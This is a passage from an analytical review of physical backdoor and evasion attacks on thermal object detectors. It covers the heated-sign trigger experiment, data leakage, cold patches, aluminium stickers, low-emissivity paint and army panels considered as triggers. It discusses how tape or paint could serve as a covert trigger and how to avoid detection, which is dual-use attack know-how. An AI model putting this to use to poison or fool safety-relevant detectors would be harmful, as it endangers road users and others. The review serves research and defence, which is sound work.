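The team may have chosen the two sign temperatures because they fall in the darkest and brightest of the four ranges it had used for temperature gating on the computer.

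The formula is a curve that fitted the team's measurements over a span of about 19 degrees. It cannot be a law of radiation, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, so the fourth power of a Celsius temperature has no physical meaning. The formula even gives a surface at −30 °C the same brightness as one at +30 °C, since a negative number raised to the fourth power is positive. On a winter street where everything is below 18 °C, it would make the whole picture black.

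The choice of curve affects the result even within the 19 degrees. If brightness instead rises linearly with the fourth power of the temperature in kelvin, with black still at 18.2 °C and white at 37.1 °C, the warm sign hardly changes, at a grey level of 250. The cool sign goes from 56 to about 107, which moves it from the darkest range well into the next one.

Small errors in temperature matter too. By the team's formula, a change of 1 °C shifts the grey level by about 11 near the cool sign's temperature and 28 near the warm sign's. If they read the sign's temperature from the camera, an error of up to 3 °C in either direction would put the cool sign's grey level anywhere from 29 to 94.

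This doesn't undermine the outdoor success rates, because in those tests the camera converted heat into brightness without the formula. But it does weaken the link between the two halves of the study, because a block of grey level 192 corresponds to about 34.8 °C in the scenes the team measured and to a different temperature elsewhere.

### Did the detector see the test scenes in training?

A video contains long runs of nearly identical frames. If some of these frames go into the training set and their neighbours go into the test set, the test partly measures how well the detector remembers scenes it has already seen, a problem researchers call data leakage.

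Yin and colleagues say they split the unmarked frames nine to one between training and testing, which leaves about 80 unmarked test frames for each type of trigger. They do not say which marked frames they used for training and which for testing, or whether the two sets came from separate recordings. At 25 frames a second, 472 consecutive frames last 19 seconds. The team may have picked frames further apart, but a drive along one route still shows the same parked cars repeatedly.

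Leakage can raise a detector's score considerably. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment on Cirrus, a set of driving sequences. The researchers started with a split that had no leakage and added leakage in steps. The detector's mAP rose by more than 12 percent in each of the first two steps.

The problem is also common. Some of the engineers interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had caused it, one by pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) took HIT-UAV, a public set of thermal images taken from drones, and grouped frames that seemed to belong together into 39 blocks. Every block had frames in both the training set and the test set.

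A simple way to reduce the risk is to keep neighbouring frames on the same side of the split. *A Paired RGB-Thermal Benchmark and the MaxSPD-YOLO Detector for Small Road-User Detection* (2026) did this for most neighbours by dividing FLIR's training images into blocks of 50 consecutive frames, or about 25 seconds of driving. A stricter method is to keep whole recordings together. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser scanners on vehicles, does this and also counts each recording as a single observation, because its frames share the same objects, weather and road.

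The strength of the outdoor evidence depends heavily on how many different cars were tested, which Yin and colleagues do not report. If the top rate of 98.38 percent is a simple share of marked cars, rounded to two decimals, the smallest total that can produce it is 185, with 182 successes. If these were 185 independent trials, the true rate would probably lie between about 95 and 99 percent. But they may have been repeated views of a few cars. If there were only ten cars, and all were fooled every time, the result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74 percent for new cars.

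Leakage is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the warm and the cool sign. The team also filmed the same route without the sign and kept the correct labels on the cars in that footage, so training would have penalised a detector that had merely memorised which cars to miss. To tell the recordings apart without using the sign, a detector would have needed another cue, such as a change in sunlight or in the camera's brightness scale. The warm sign was probably among the hottest things in view, so it could have changed that scale, but the sign itself is the more obvious cue. The detectors therefore very likely learned to react to the sign, though their success rate in a parking lot they had never seen could still be well below 95 percent.

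### Better scores after poisoning

Poisoning usually lowers a detector's accuracy on unmarked images, but in the outdoor test the detectors with the object-affecting backdoor scored higher than the unpoisoned one. False labels are unlikely to improve a detector, so something else in the comparison probably explains the higher scores.

The simplest explanation is that the poisoned detectors had more training images. If the unpoisoned detector trained on only 709 unmarked frames (nine tenths of the 788), adding the marked frames would give the poisoned ones up to 472 more, an increase of two thirds. Only some of the cars had a sign next to them, so most of the labels in the extra frames were presumably correct, as were all the labels in any counter-example frames. A detector trained on only 709 images would benefit a lot from several hundred more of the same place.

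Leakage could add to this, because the marked and unmarked videos followed the same route. The extra training frames may show the same cars as the unmarked test frames, from almost the same angle. Chance may also play a part, since scores on a test set of about 80 frames are noisy.

To separate these explanations, a tester could train the unpoisoned detector on the same frames, including the marked ones, with correct labels. Any remaining difference would then come from the false labels or from chance. Until someone does this, the higher scores are not evidence that the backdoor leaves the detector's performance unharmed. The extra images an attacker supplies may hide the harm, though, and a real contractor who supplied poisoned data would also be adding images.

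### What the team did not vary

All reported results come from warm weather, with air temperatures within a two-degree range. There were no tests in winter or at night. On a street at 5 °C, even the 26.6 °C sign would be one of the warmest things in the image, and the detector might treat it as the hot version.

The test also used only one camera. According to *I bought HT-301 on amazon.uk*, a buyer's review on an electronics forum, the camera's phone app saves only enlarged pictures of 1,420 by 1,080 pixels, about 14 times as many pixels as the sensor records. If the team used that app, its software filled in most of the pixels that the detector received. Another camera would fill them in differently, or not at all.

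The team also didn't test the sign at long range, where the sensor's limits become severe. The sellers list a 17-micrometre pixel spacing and a 13-millimetre lens, so each pixel covers about 13 centimetres at 100 metres and 65 centimetres at 500 metres. At that longer distance, a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind spans less than three pixels, and a sign next to it might not fill one pixel.

Developers of military detectors test for range separately. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports two tests on U.S. Army thermal videos of vehicles and people. In one, the training and test images came from the same distances. In the other, the detector trained on nearer targets and was tested on more distant ones. A similar test of the heated sign would show whether the detector had learned the sign itself or only its appearance from a few metres away.

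### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have repeated the outdoor experiment or run any other physical test of a backdoor in a thermal detector. Jiao and colleagues cite the outdoor experiment as an example of a physical attack but ran only digital tests.

Researchers who work with real objects and thermal cameras have concentrated on evasion. All the physical infrared attacks reviewed in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) are evasion attacks, including some that use light bulbs or heating films. According to the review, heaters are hard to use for long because they need power and careful control. *AdvDyn* (2026) lists the same drawbacks and adds that heated devices lose heat to the air. The heated sign would have had the same problems, and it would have been harder to keep at 36.8 °C on a cold or windy day than in air that was already above 30 °C.

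Physical backdoor tests have continued with other sensors. *MOBA* (2025) planted a backdoor in a detector for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and used a rectangular "Baby on Board" sign as the trigger. It recorded about 500 samples with the sign, deliberately varying the angle and distance. Each thermal experiment had roughly as many marked frames, but the roadside test held angle and distance fixed, among other conditions.

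## What do heated, cooled and insulating patches show without any poisoning?

Evasion researchers have tested many more thermal markings than the one heated sign, at measured distances, from all sides, and in sunshine and fog. These researchers didn't poison any detectors, but their experiments can show whether a camera can reliably record a man-made thermal pattern outside the laboratory, which a trigger also requires.

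### Light bulbs and insulation

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe was the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. They first used software to set the grey level of every point in a patch, as attackers do with colour images. This patch worked on the computer, but its grain was too fine to reproduce with heat. They then viewed a single bulb through a thermal camera and saw a soft round spot whose brightness fades from the centre along a bell curve. They restricted the software to patterns made of 22 such spots, so the design included the blurred edges from the start.

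In the physical test, people walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board of the same size, and once with no board. They were 3 to 15 metres from the camera and up to 45 degrees to either side, and each condition yielded 1,853 frames. The detector's average precision fell by 34.48 percent with the bulb board and by 14.91 percent with the blank board, so covering part of the body may account for more than two fifths of the bulb board's effect. In simulation, the drops had been 64.12 and 29.69 percent, so the real bulb board was about half as effective as the simulated one.

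Distance may explain some of this loss. The camera was an HTI-301, the model that Yin and colleagues later used for the heated sign. With the lens its sellers list, the 35-centimetre board would be about 90 pixels wide at 3 metres but only 18 at 15 metres, too few to distinguish 22 bulbs. Zhu and colleagues pooled all distances, so their result doesn't show how quickly the effect faded with distance. In their digital tests, halving the patch's side length removed much of the effect.

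Later designs blocked body heat instead of adding heat. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used aerogel, a very light insulating material that looks evenly dark on a warm body. Software could vary only the patch's outline and position. The attack succeeded in 94.67 percent of video frames when the person stood indoors, 4 metres away and facing the camera. The rate was 87.70 percent outdoors, 83.38 percent at an angle of 30 degrees and 77.25 percent at 6 metres. On a vehicle, it succeeded in 696 of 750 frames, or 92.8 percent. Each figure for people comes from about 20 seconds of video, so these results share a weakness with the heated-sign results, in that the many frames provide few independent observations.

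Wei and colleagues tested how much shape and position matter, but only on a computer. The patch with both optimised succeeded 93.60 percent of the time. Ordinary shapes in the optimised position averaged 54.16 percent, and the optimised shape in random positions averaged 59.68 percent. When neither was optimised, the attack never succeeded, which suggests that covering part of the body with insulation is not enough by itself.

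### Hot and cold blocks

Warming and cooling packs are even simpler, since each appears in the image as a plain light or dark block. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared blocks arranged by software with randomly placed blocks in digital images. With seven blocks of the largest size, the arranged ones hid 89.9 percent of the people and the random ones 64.6 percent. With one block of that size, the figures were 14.7 and 7.0 percent. Their physical test used a camera with only 160 by 120 pixels, at distances of up to 4 metres.

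In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the arrangement mattered much less. In digital tests, seven arranged blocks succeeded 49.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.6 percent for seven random ones. The physical version combined hot blocks, which averaged 53 °C for six hours, with cold blocks, which could stay at 24 °C for four hours. At 3.8 metres, it succeeded every time from every angle tested. Results were erratic farther away. The success rate was 45.8 percent at 5.4 metres and 60 degrees, for example, but 100 percent at 8.6 metres from the front. Hu and colleagues report no physical test with random blocks.

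One of their results shows that a high attack success rate does not always mean the detector missed people. At 8.6 metres and 120 degrees, the attack succeeded 86.4 percent of the time, yet the detector's average precision was 100 percent, which means that it found everyone. Most likely, the success rate ignores boxes below a minimum confidence score, whereas average precision includes them. If so, the detector still found the people but gave them lower confidence scores, and a user could recover many of them by lowering the minimum, though this would also cause more false alarms.

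Contrast had a large effect in these experiments. Hu and colleagues found that dark blocks succeeded 73.89 percent of the time in digital images, compared with only 28.09 percent for blocks close to the brightness of a human body. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) reports a similar gap for a grid of cold patches, which succeeded 80 percent of the time when black and 27.78 percent when a light grey close to the shade of the people. This agrees with the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that a thermal trigger should differ clearly in brightness from the car.

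### One cold pattern for everyone

Most of these designs were optimised for a particular person, pose or image. *Thermal Topology Collapse* describes a cold-patch pattern that a wearer can use without adapting it first. Its blocks have smooth, curved edges because heat spreads and real patches cannot reproduce fine detail.

The team ran digital tests with nine detectors on five sets of thermal images, optimising one pattern for each combination. The success rate, averaged over the detectors, ranged from 52.59 to 77.90 percent across the image sets. Individual rates varied far more. On the FLIR images, the attack succeeded 89.91 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN but only 20.20 percent of the time against DETR.

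The physical test involved a single detector, YOLO v3, and one camera with 384 by 288 sensing elements. The team took 232 images at seven distances. Success means that the detector's confidence in a person it would otherwise have found fell below 0.5:

| Distance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4.8 to 6.0 m | 100% |
| 6.6 m | 96.77% |
| 7.2 m | 96.55% |
| 7.8 m | 87.10% |
| 8.4 m | 85.29% |

The paper gives an overall success rate of 92.59 percent, but the rates at the seven distances average about 95 percent, and it does not explain the difference. The team attributes the decline with distance to the smaller image of the person and the blurring of fine thermal contrast. The paper reports no results for different angles or air temperatures, or for plain or randomly placed cold patches on the same people. The patches stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours, but the team did not measure how the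 success rate changed during that time.

The real patches did better than the simulated ones, which succeeded against the same detector 62.42 percent of the time on the FLIR images. The hot and cold blocks showed a similar gap, succeeding 49.2 percent of the time in digital images and 93.0 percent in physical tests from the front. Real patches are less precise than simulated ones, so the physical tests were probably easier in some other way. They may have involved only a few people in a few scenes, or the real patches may have covered more of the body. Testing a random pattern on the same people would have helped to separate these explanations.

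### A test with better controls

Five years after the bulb board, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling*, ran a physical test with that kind of control. They put squares of aerogel inside a thin coat, in an arrangement that software had optimised against YOLO v9. A second coat had the same number of squares in random places, and a third had none. Eight volunteers took part and turned around slowly, 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, which gave 6,000 images. The table shows the share of people the detector missed:

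| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random squares | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Optimised squares | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The optimised arrangement's success rate was about 54 percentage points higher than the random one's, both indoors and outdoors. This difference is much better evidence than a high success rate alone. The rates are not directly comparable with the 92.59 percent for the cold patch, because Zhu and colleagues counted a person as detected only at a confidence of 0.7 or more, and a stricter threshold makes an attack look more successful.

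They also varied the conditions one at a time. The coat worked more than 77 percent of the time from every angle, because it had squares on all sides. Its success rate was 78.08 percent in sunshine, 75.83 percent under cloud and 74.58 percent in fog. The rate fell slowly over five hours of wear, from 83.17 to 77.83 percent, and dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. For people standing, crossing their arms covered the squares on the chest and reduced the rate from 81.06 to 60.79 percent.

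Hot weather weakens the pattern, though the team gives no success rates by air temperature. Insulation looks dark because its outer surface stays cooler than the clothed body around it. Above about 30 °C that difference shrinks, and the squares fade into the coat. Yin and colleagues tested the heated sign in weather this hot. A heater can still produce contrast because it can get hotter than its surroundings. But *AdvDyn*, which instead uses a patch with switchable emissivity, names heat spreading as a problem for heating elements.

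### What carries over to a trigger

A patch that fails to evade a detector may still work as a trigger. An evasion patch has to exploit a weakness in the detector, while a trigger only needs to be recognisable, and the camera may have recorded the pattern even when evasion fails.

Tiliwalidi and colleagues tested their cold grid on real people at six distances and twelve angles, and it fooled YOLO v3 in 91.86 percent of cases on average. They then gave the images that had fooled YOLO v3 to another detector, RetinaNet. At 7 to 11 metres, the attack failed completely in 57 of the 60 combinations of distance and angle. RetinaNet apparently lacked YOLO v3's weakness to the pattern, but a poisoned RetinaNet might still have learned to react to it.

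We can learn more about visibility from successful evasion. In the outdoor coat test, the detector missed 76.85 percent of the people in the optimised coat and 8.38 percent of those in an ordinary one. The squares must have changed the result in roughly 68 percent of the images, and the camera probably recorded them in many more. So a thermal pattern can survive folds in clothing, movement, fog and several hours of wear, at least within 8 metres, which supports the physical part of the case for thermal triggers.

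The success rates of evasion patches do not predict those of backdoor triggers. The evasion rates depend on how well software matched a pattern to a particular detector, a step that an attacker who plants a backdoor can skip. There is therefore no reason to expect a trigger to come close to an evasion patch's 92.59 percent rate, or to expect DETR to resist a backdoor because it resisted the cold patch.

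Experiments on defence show that training can greatly change a detector's response to the same pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse* retrained YOLO v3 on five patched images for every clean one, and the success rate of the digital cold patch fell from 86.21 to 28.16 percent. Poisoning also trains a detector on patched images, but with false labels. Retraining had much less effect in the coat study, which used one patched image for every nine clean ones. The digital success rate fell only from 86.38 to 75.10 percent. Yet Yin and colleagues planted an effective backdoor by poisoning just 5 percent of the data. It may be easier for a detector to learn that a block on a car means "no car" than to learn to recognise a person from the parts of the body that the patches leave visible.

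The range limits of evasion patterns carry over to triggers only in part, so the coat's 8-metre limit is a poor guide to a trigger's range. An evasion pattern loses its effect when its inner details blur together. A plain warm rectangle has no such details, so it might remain recognisable farther away. But as it shrinks in the image, it becomes harder to tell from a car's ordinary warm spots, which was probably also true of the very small blocks in the digital experiments by Yin and colleagues.

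The control conditions also indicate how many of a trigger's apparent successes may be unrelated to a backdoor. Outdoors, random squares that nobody had optimised raised an unpoisoned detector's miss rate for people by about 15 percentage points.

Most of this evidence concerns people, whose bodies give off steady heat that insulation can block. A car left in the cold all night gives off almost none, so an insulating patch on it could be nearly invisible. A patch at 24 °C looks dark on a person but would look bright on that car. The only physical evidence for vehicles in these studies is the 750 frames from Wei and colleagues. Tiliwalidi and colleagues tested their cold grid on vehicles only in digital images, where its success rate ranged from 14.71 percent against DETR to 86.45 percent against YOLO v3.

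## Can coatings and tapes do the work of a heater?

No published backdoor for thermal cameras appears to use a coating or tape as its trigger. Yin and colleagues chose a heater because its appearance can change, yet most of their digital attacks used a block with a fixed grey level. Attacks with a black block, which represents the coldest thing in view, succeeded about 97 percent of the time. Low-emissivity tape can look like a cold block without a power supply.

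It is less certain that real tape or paint looks cold reliably enough for a poisoned detector to recognise it. No experiment has tested this, so the evidence has to come from markings that people made for other purposes, mainly to evade detectors and prevent friendly fire.

### Triggers for other sensors

The nearest published case is *MOBA*, the LiDAR backdoor whose trigger was a car sign that relied on titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most house paint. The attack succeeded 93.50 percent of the time, although the attacker could alter only a small part of the training data and had no access to the training process. So a coating can be a physical trigger for at least one kind of sensor. But the LiDAR's laser works at 0.905 micrometres, in the near infrared. A thermal camera would probably record a patch of titanium dioxide paint much like the paint next to it, as happened with the painted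 Red Cross emblem.

MOBA also considered aluminium, copper, plastic and paper. A smooth surface can return a laser beam strongly only if the beam hits it almost head-on, so MOBA gave four times as much weight to diffuse reflection, which scatters light in many directions. Smooth metal film also reflects thermal infrared like a mirror, so its apparent temperature depends on what it reflects at a given viewing angle.

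Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, planted backdoors in traffic-sign detectors that use ordinary colour cameras. Their trigger was a shape drawn in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. The attacker can therefore switch the trigger on and off from a distance, which plain tape does not allow. However, the ink emits visible light, which a thermal camera does not detect, and the attack was designed for an attacker who fully controls training.

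Near-infrared markings also act on other sensors. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. The sensors in ordinary digital cameras respond to light slightly beyond red, and many car makers leave out the filter that would block it, partly because the filter makes the camera worse in the dark. The patterns fooled sign-recognition systems up to 100 percent of the time in some conditions, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. Nobody had poisoned these systems. Zimmer and colleagues also built a program that detects the patterns, with an F1 score of up to 99 percent. (The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that raise an alarm.)

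A thermal image would not show the projected patterns or the reflection from a soldier's flag patch, so successful tests of such markings provide no evidence about thermal triggers.

### Aluminium film on real cars

The best evidence about vehicles comes from *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which put stickers of thin aluminium film on two Mercedes saloons, one black and one white. The film had an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the car. Software designed the stickers' shapes and positions to make Faster R-CNN miss the car from any side.

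The team filmed the cars in open and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25 °C, and sampled 3,688 images from 30 videos. For comparison, they also filmed the same cars with randomly cut stickers and with none. A car counted as missed if the detector returned no well-placed box with a confidence of at least 0.6. The table gives the share of cars missed, along with results for heated scale models and for a computer model of the car:

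| Test | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% |
| Scale models, 1:24 | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% |
| Computer model | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |

On the real cars with the engine running, random stickers raised the miss rate by less than 6 percentage points. Low-emissivity patches therefore do little by themselves to an unpoisoned Faster R-CNN, and most of the attack's success came from the design. The camera must have recorded the stickers' shapes and positions clearly for the design to matter so much.

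This would also make a tape backdoor fairly easy to confirm. If a poisoned Faster R-CNN missed nearly every car with a plain strip of tape, the tape alone could explain only a few of the misses. Yin and colleagues published no comparable control for their heated board.

The random stickers had a larger effect on some other detectors. On the computer model, they raised the miss rate from 25.15 to 50.00 percent for YOLO v3 and from 15.27 to 45.81 percent for SSD, another common detector. The real-car test used only Faster R-CNN, for which the computer model overstated the effect of random stickers about threefold. The other detectors might also do better on real cars than on the computer model, but a tester would have to check each one.

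The real-car results also come from two cars of the same model in one kind of weather. The 3,688 images contain many similar views, so the small gap between 91.49 percent with the engine running and 88.42 percent with it off could be partly due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stickers stood out less with the engine off.

### Paint in the right colour

Aluminium film is easy to spot on a dark car, but a low-emissivity surface does not have to look metallic. Lance Kelly of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group describes paints in five camouflage colours with an average emissivity of 0.5 or less, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary military paint. When Kelly heated two panels of nearly the same colour to 100 °C, the one with the low-emissivity paint looked much cooler in a thermal image.

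These paints are meant to hide the hot parts of aircraft, ships and vehicles from heat-seeking weapons. Kelly recommends them only for hot spots, because a vehicle covered in low-emissivity paint would have trouble losing heat and would warm up. A small patch would avoid that problem. It could also be almost impossible to find by eye, so an inspector looking for thermal markings would need a thermal camera.

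After two years outdoors in the state of Victoria, the paint showed practically no chalking. Its colour had changed only slightly, though about twice as much as an ordinary aircraft paint's. Dirt is a greater threat than weather, because a layer of high-emissivity grime hides the paint's surface. In a test with soot and hydraulic fluid, washing removed 99 percent of the staining from the new paint and 95 percent from the ordinary one. The result held over three rounds of soiling and washing, but a vehicle in use may go a long time between washes.

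Neither paint nor film can produce contrast if the vehicle is as warm as everything around it. The table applies the apparent-temperature formula to a car bonnet with an emissivity of 0.8 in an underground car park, where the walls and ceiling are at 25 °C. It shows how much colder the marking would look than the bonnet:

| Marking | Emissivity | Bonnet at 47 °C | Bonnet at 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
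| Low-emissivity paint | 0.5 | 6.4 °C | 0.6 °C |
| Aluminium film | 0.1 | 15.5 °C | 1.4 °C |

A car that stopped an hour ago probably falls between the two columns. Zhu and colleagues pooled their results from open and underground car parks and did not test a car that had stood overnight. Their rate of 88.42 percent is therefore weak evidence about a fully cooled car under a roof, where the film should be almost invisible in infrared.

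### Is emissivity steadier than temperature?

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that emissivity patterns are more stable than temperature patterns. Wind, sunlight and the state of the engine change a surface's temperature, while emissivity is a property of the material. Suppose a patch combines a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 and a coated metal with an emissivity of 0.15, both at the same temperature. If each emits in proportion to its emissivity times the fourth power of its temperature, the ceramic emits six times as much as the metal. Warming the whole patch evenly doesn't change this ratio, because both emissions rise by the same factor.

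This is true of the emitted radiation, but the camera also receives what the patch reflects, and the metal reflects far more than the ceramic. If the patch is at 27 °C and its surroundings are at 17 °C, the total radiation leaving the ceramic, including reflection, is only about 1.1 times that leaving the metal. If the surroundings warm to 27 °C, the ratio is 1 and the pattern disappears.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge reflection but leave it out of their formula, arguing that objects in traffic are usually warmer than their surroundings and emit much more infrared than they reflect. This argument holds for a hot bonnet but not for a parked car. Their tests could not have exposed the error because they were all digital or simulated, and the same formula set how the patches looked in the infrared images.

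Their control results are more useful. Across three sets of images and five detectors, optimised patches succeeded 64.1 to 86.1 percent of the time and random ones 1.9 to 16.5 percent. This agrees with the car-sticker study's finding that a low-emissivity shape without a special design rarely fools an unpoisoned detector, though these patches were never made as physical objects.

The case for emissivity is stronger at the edges, where a strip of film keeps a sharper border than a warm patch because the change in emissivity ends where the film ends. This should help a detector learn the strip's shape, if there is enough contrast to see it.

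Coloured coatings can also change a surface's temperature. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes foam boards printed in graded colours, which researchers recorded with visible and infrared cameras to design patches that fool both. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so they probably get warmer, and foam keeps the heat from spreading. Such a marking would be easy to see and would lose much of its infrared contrast without sunlight.

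### Switching emissivity with electricity

A patch that changes its emissivity electrically could combine the sharp edges of tape with some of a heater's control. *AdvDyn* describes evasion tests of such a patch on people, but its most successful results come from fixed patches of aluminium foil and insulating tape. Indoors, the team filmed people from 2 to 8 metres away, from the front and from 45 degrees to either side, and the detector missed 94.45 percent of them. It missed 82.42 percent in front of vegetation and 52.78 percent in front of buildings, for an average of 76.55 percent over the three settings.

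The team then designed one pattern for vegetation and another for buildings, and tested both as fixed patches and on the switchable device:

| Patch and pattern | In front of vegetation | In front of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Fixed, pattern for vegetation | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Fixed, pattern for buildings | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Switchable, pattern for vegetation | 82.35% | 41.67% |
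| Switchable, pattern for buildings | 68.63% | 56.25% |

According to the abstract, switching achieves a success rate of up to 91.55 percent, but the detailed results don't contain that figure. The highest outdoor rate is 91.18 percent, for a fixed foil patch, and the switchable device never exceeded 82.35 percent. Switching to the right pattern still raised the device's success rate over the wrong pattern, by 13.7 percentage points in front of vegetation and 14.6 points in front of buildings.

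The device probably did worse than foil because its contrast was lower. Its emissivity changes by 0.32, less than half the difference between aluminium film and a car. In the thermal images, its dark and bright areas differed by only 2 to 3 °C.

A temperature gate actually responds to brightness, so in principle it could respond to a patch that never warms up. But a change of 2 to 3 °C may be too small. The brightness formula of Yin and colleagues covers about 19 °C from black to white, so a change of that size shifts the brightness by an average of 27 to 40 grey levels. Each of the team's four gates was 64 levels wide, so the patch would leave the gate only if its brightness was already near the edge. The heated sign had a much larger difference of 10.2 °C between its two states.

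AdvDyn reports that the best evasion pattern depends on the background. A trigger only has to be recognisable, so the large drop in front of buildings may matter less for it. But windows and metal panels can also form cold rectangles in a thermal image, so a plain rectangular trigger might set off the backdoor by accident more often in a city than in a field.

### Panels against friendly fire

Armies have used low-emissivity markings on vehicles for decades. According to FAS, the U.S. programme began in December 1992, after Army captain David Jessup suggested using thermal tape to identify friendly vehicles. By early 1996 the Army had issued 5,824 sets of identification panels, with three to five panels per vehicle so that at least one would be visible from any side.

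The panels need no power. *Section VI. Quick Fix Combat Identification Program*, a page from an Army vehicle manual, says the crew can remove the cold spot by turning a panel over to show its painted side. It also tells crews not to paint the tape. Ordinary paint would give the tape a high emissivity, so the tape would look about as warm as the vehicle.

Another page of the manual, *Combat Identification Panel (CIP) Mounting Instructions*, recommends mounting the panels at 20 degrees from vertical. The manual gives no reason, but the tilt probably helps the panel reflect the sky, which is also when the Red Cross tape works best. For an observer at the same height, a vertical mirror reflects the landscape near the horizon. Tilting it upward by 20 degrees raises the reflected line of sight by 40 degrees, usually well into the sky. A panel bent forward by a branch would reflect the ground and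 lose much of its contrast.

The manual also warns that built-up dirt can make the panels less effective at maximum range, and tells crews to check them through another vehicle's thermal viewer from at least 1,500 metres away, far beyond the distances in the evasion experiments. At that range, one pixel of the small camera that Yin and colleagues used would cover about 2 metres, more than twice the length of a panel, but military sights have much greater magnification. The crew member doing the check also knows what to look for, and the manual gives no success rates. FAS mentions tests in which the panels changed what gunners saw, also without numbers, and notes that trees and terrain can hide part of the pattern.

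The panels are good evidence that a low-emissivity marking can stay useful outdoors for years if someone keeps it clean and correctly tilted. An attacker who leaves a strip of tape on a vehicle for months may not be able to do that.

### Could a detector learn the panel by accident?

Army panels could become a kind of trigger without an attacker. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have tested a detector for it. An army might train a detector on its own thermal videos, where one type of friendly vehicle carries panels in nearly every video and enemy vehicles never do. The detector could learn that a cold rectangle means "friendly", because that rule fits the training labels. It might then misclassify a friendly vehicle that had lost its panels, or label an enemy vehicle friendly because it carries a cold metal sheet.

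Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models that nobody had poisoned, where a trigger of the same form makes the model fail consistently. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, attributes natural backdoors to shortcuts, which are features that a model learns to rely on because they happen to accompany a label in unpoisoned training data.

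Everyday objects can also work as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), researchers searched large photo collections for objects that often appear alongside others and used them as ready-made triggers. The models responded reliably to the triggers and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary images. But the study relied on false labels, so it shows that an existing object can be an effective trigger, not that a model would learn the link by accident.

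A detector would probably learn a weaker link between a panel and its label from correctly labeled data than between a trigger and its label from poisoned data. When an attacker labels a marked car as a person, only the trigger can explain the label. A friendly tank's own shape can explain the label "friendly" even when the tank has a panel, so the detector may learn to use the shape. The panel is likely to matter most at long range, where a vehicle is a blurry spot with little visible shape.

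The labelling policy could also create a stronger link. Some developers might label only enemy vehicles and leave friendly ones as background. The training data would then contain many unlabelled vehicles with cold rectangles, much like the data in an attack that deletes labels. The detector could learn to ignore vehicles with cold rectangles, even though every label would be correct for its purpose.

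Developers could test for this by filming the same vehicles with the panels' tape side out and then with the painted side out, and comparing the detector's results. A large difference would reveal the shortcut but not its origin. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a U.S. government research programme on backdoors, warns that natural weaknesses can make a clean model look poisoned, and that an adversary could exploit them as they would planted backdoors.

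### Heater, paint and tape compared

The options differ most in how much control they give the attacker:

| | Heater | Low-emissivity paint | Tape or film | Switchable patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Needed to stay warm | None | None | Needed to switch |
| Control | Adjustable temperature | None once applied | Can be covered or turned over | Electrical, with low contrast |
| Visibility to the eye | Ordinary-looking signboard | Can match the vehicle's colour | Often visible; army panels come in green and tan | Visible panel |
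| Main weakness | Loses heat in wind and cold | Dirt; surroundings as warm as the vehicle | Dirt, angle; surroundings as warm as the vehicle | Small change in brightness |
| Best physical evidence | Backdoor test outdoors | Heated panels in a laboratory | Evasion tests on real cars; army use | Evasion tests on people |

Tape could plausibly replace a heater on a warm vehicle for a simple backdoor that fires whenever its trigger is visible. Detectors can learn to react to a dark block, and aluminium film shows up clearly as a dark shape in thermal images. But no one has yet trained a detector on images of real tape with false labels, then tested it on new vehicles alongside an unpoisoned detector. Until someone does, any estimate of how often such a trigger would work lacks a sound basis.

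Tape that is always exposed would also be easier to discover than a heated sign, because the detector could miss the vehicle on every drive, including during tests. Covering the tape solves this only if someone can reach the vehicle to uncover it at the right moment.

Paint and tape are also poor substitutes for a heater when the backdoor has a temperature gate. A heater's controller can correct for a cold night by supplying more power. A fixed marking's apparent temperature depends on the vehicle's temperature and on what the marking reflects, so a passing cloud or a parking space under a roof could move it into or out of the gate's range.

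## How do weather and time of day change the marking?

A thermal marking works only while it looks warmer or colder than the surface around it. Outdoors, that difference keeps changing because sun, wind and sky warm and cool the marking, the vehicle and the ground at different rates.

### A parked car over 24 hours

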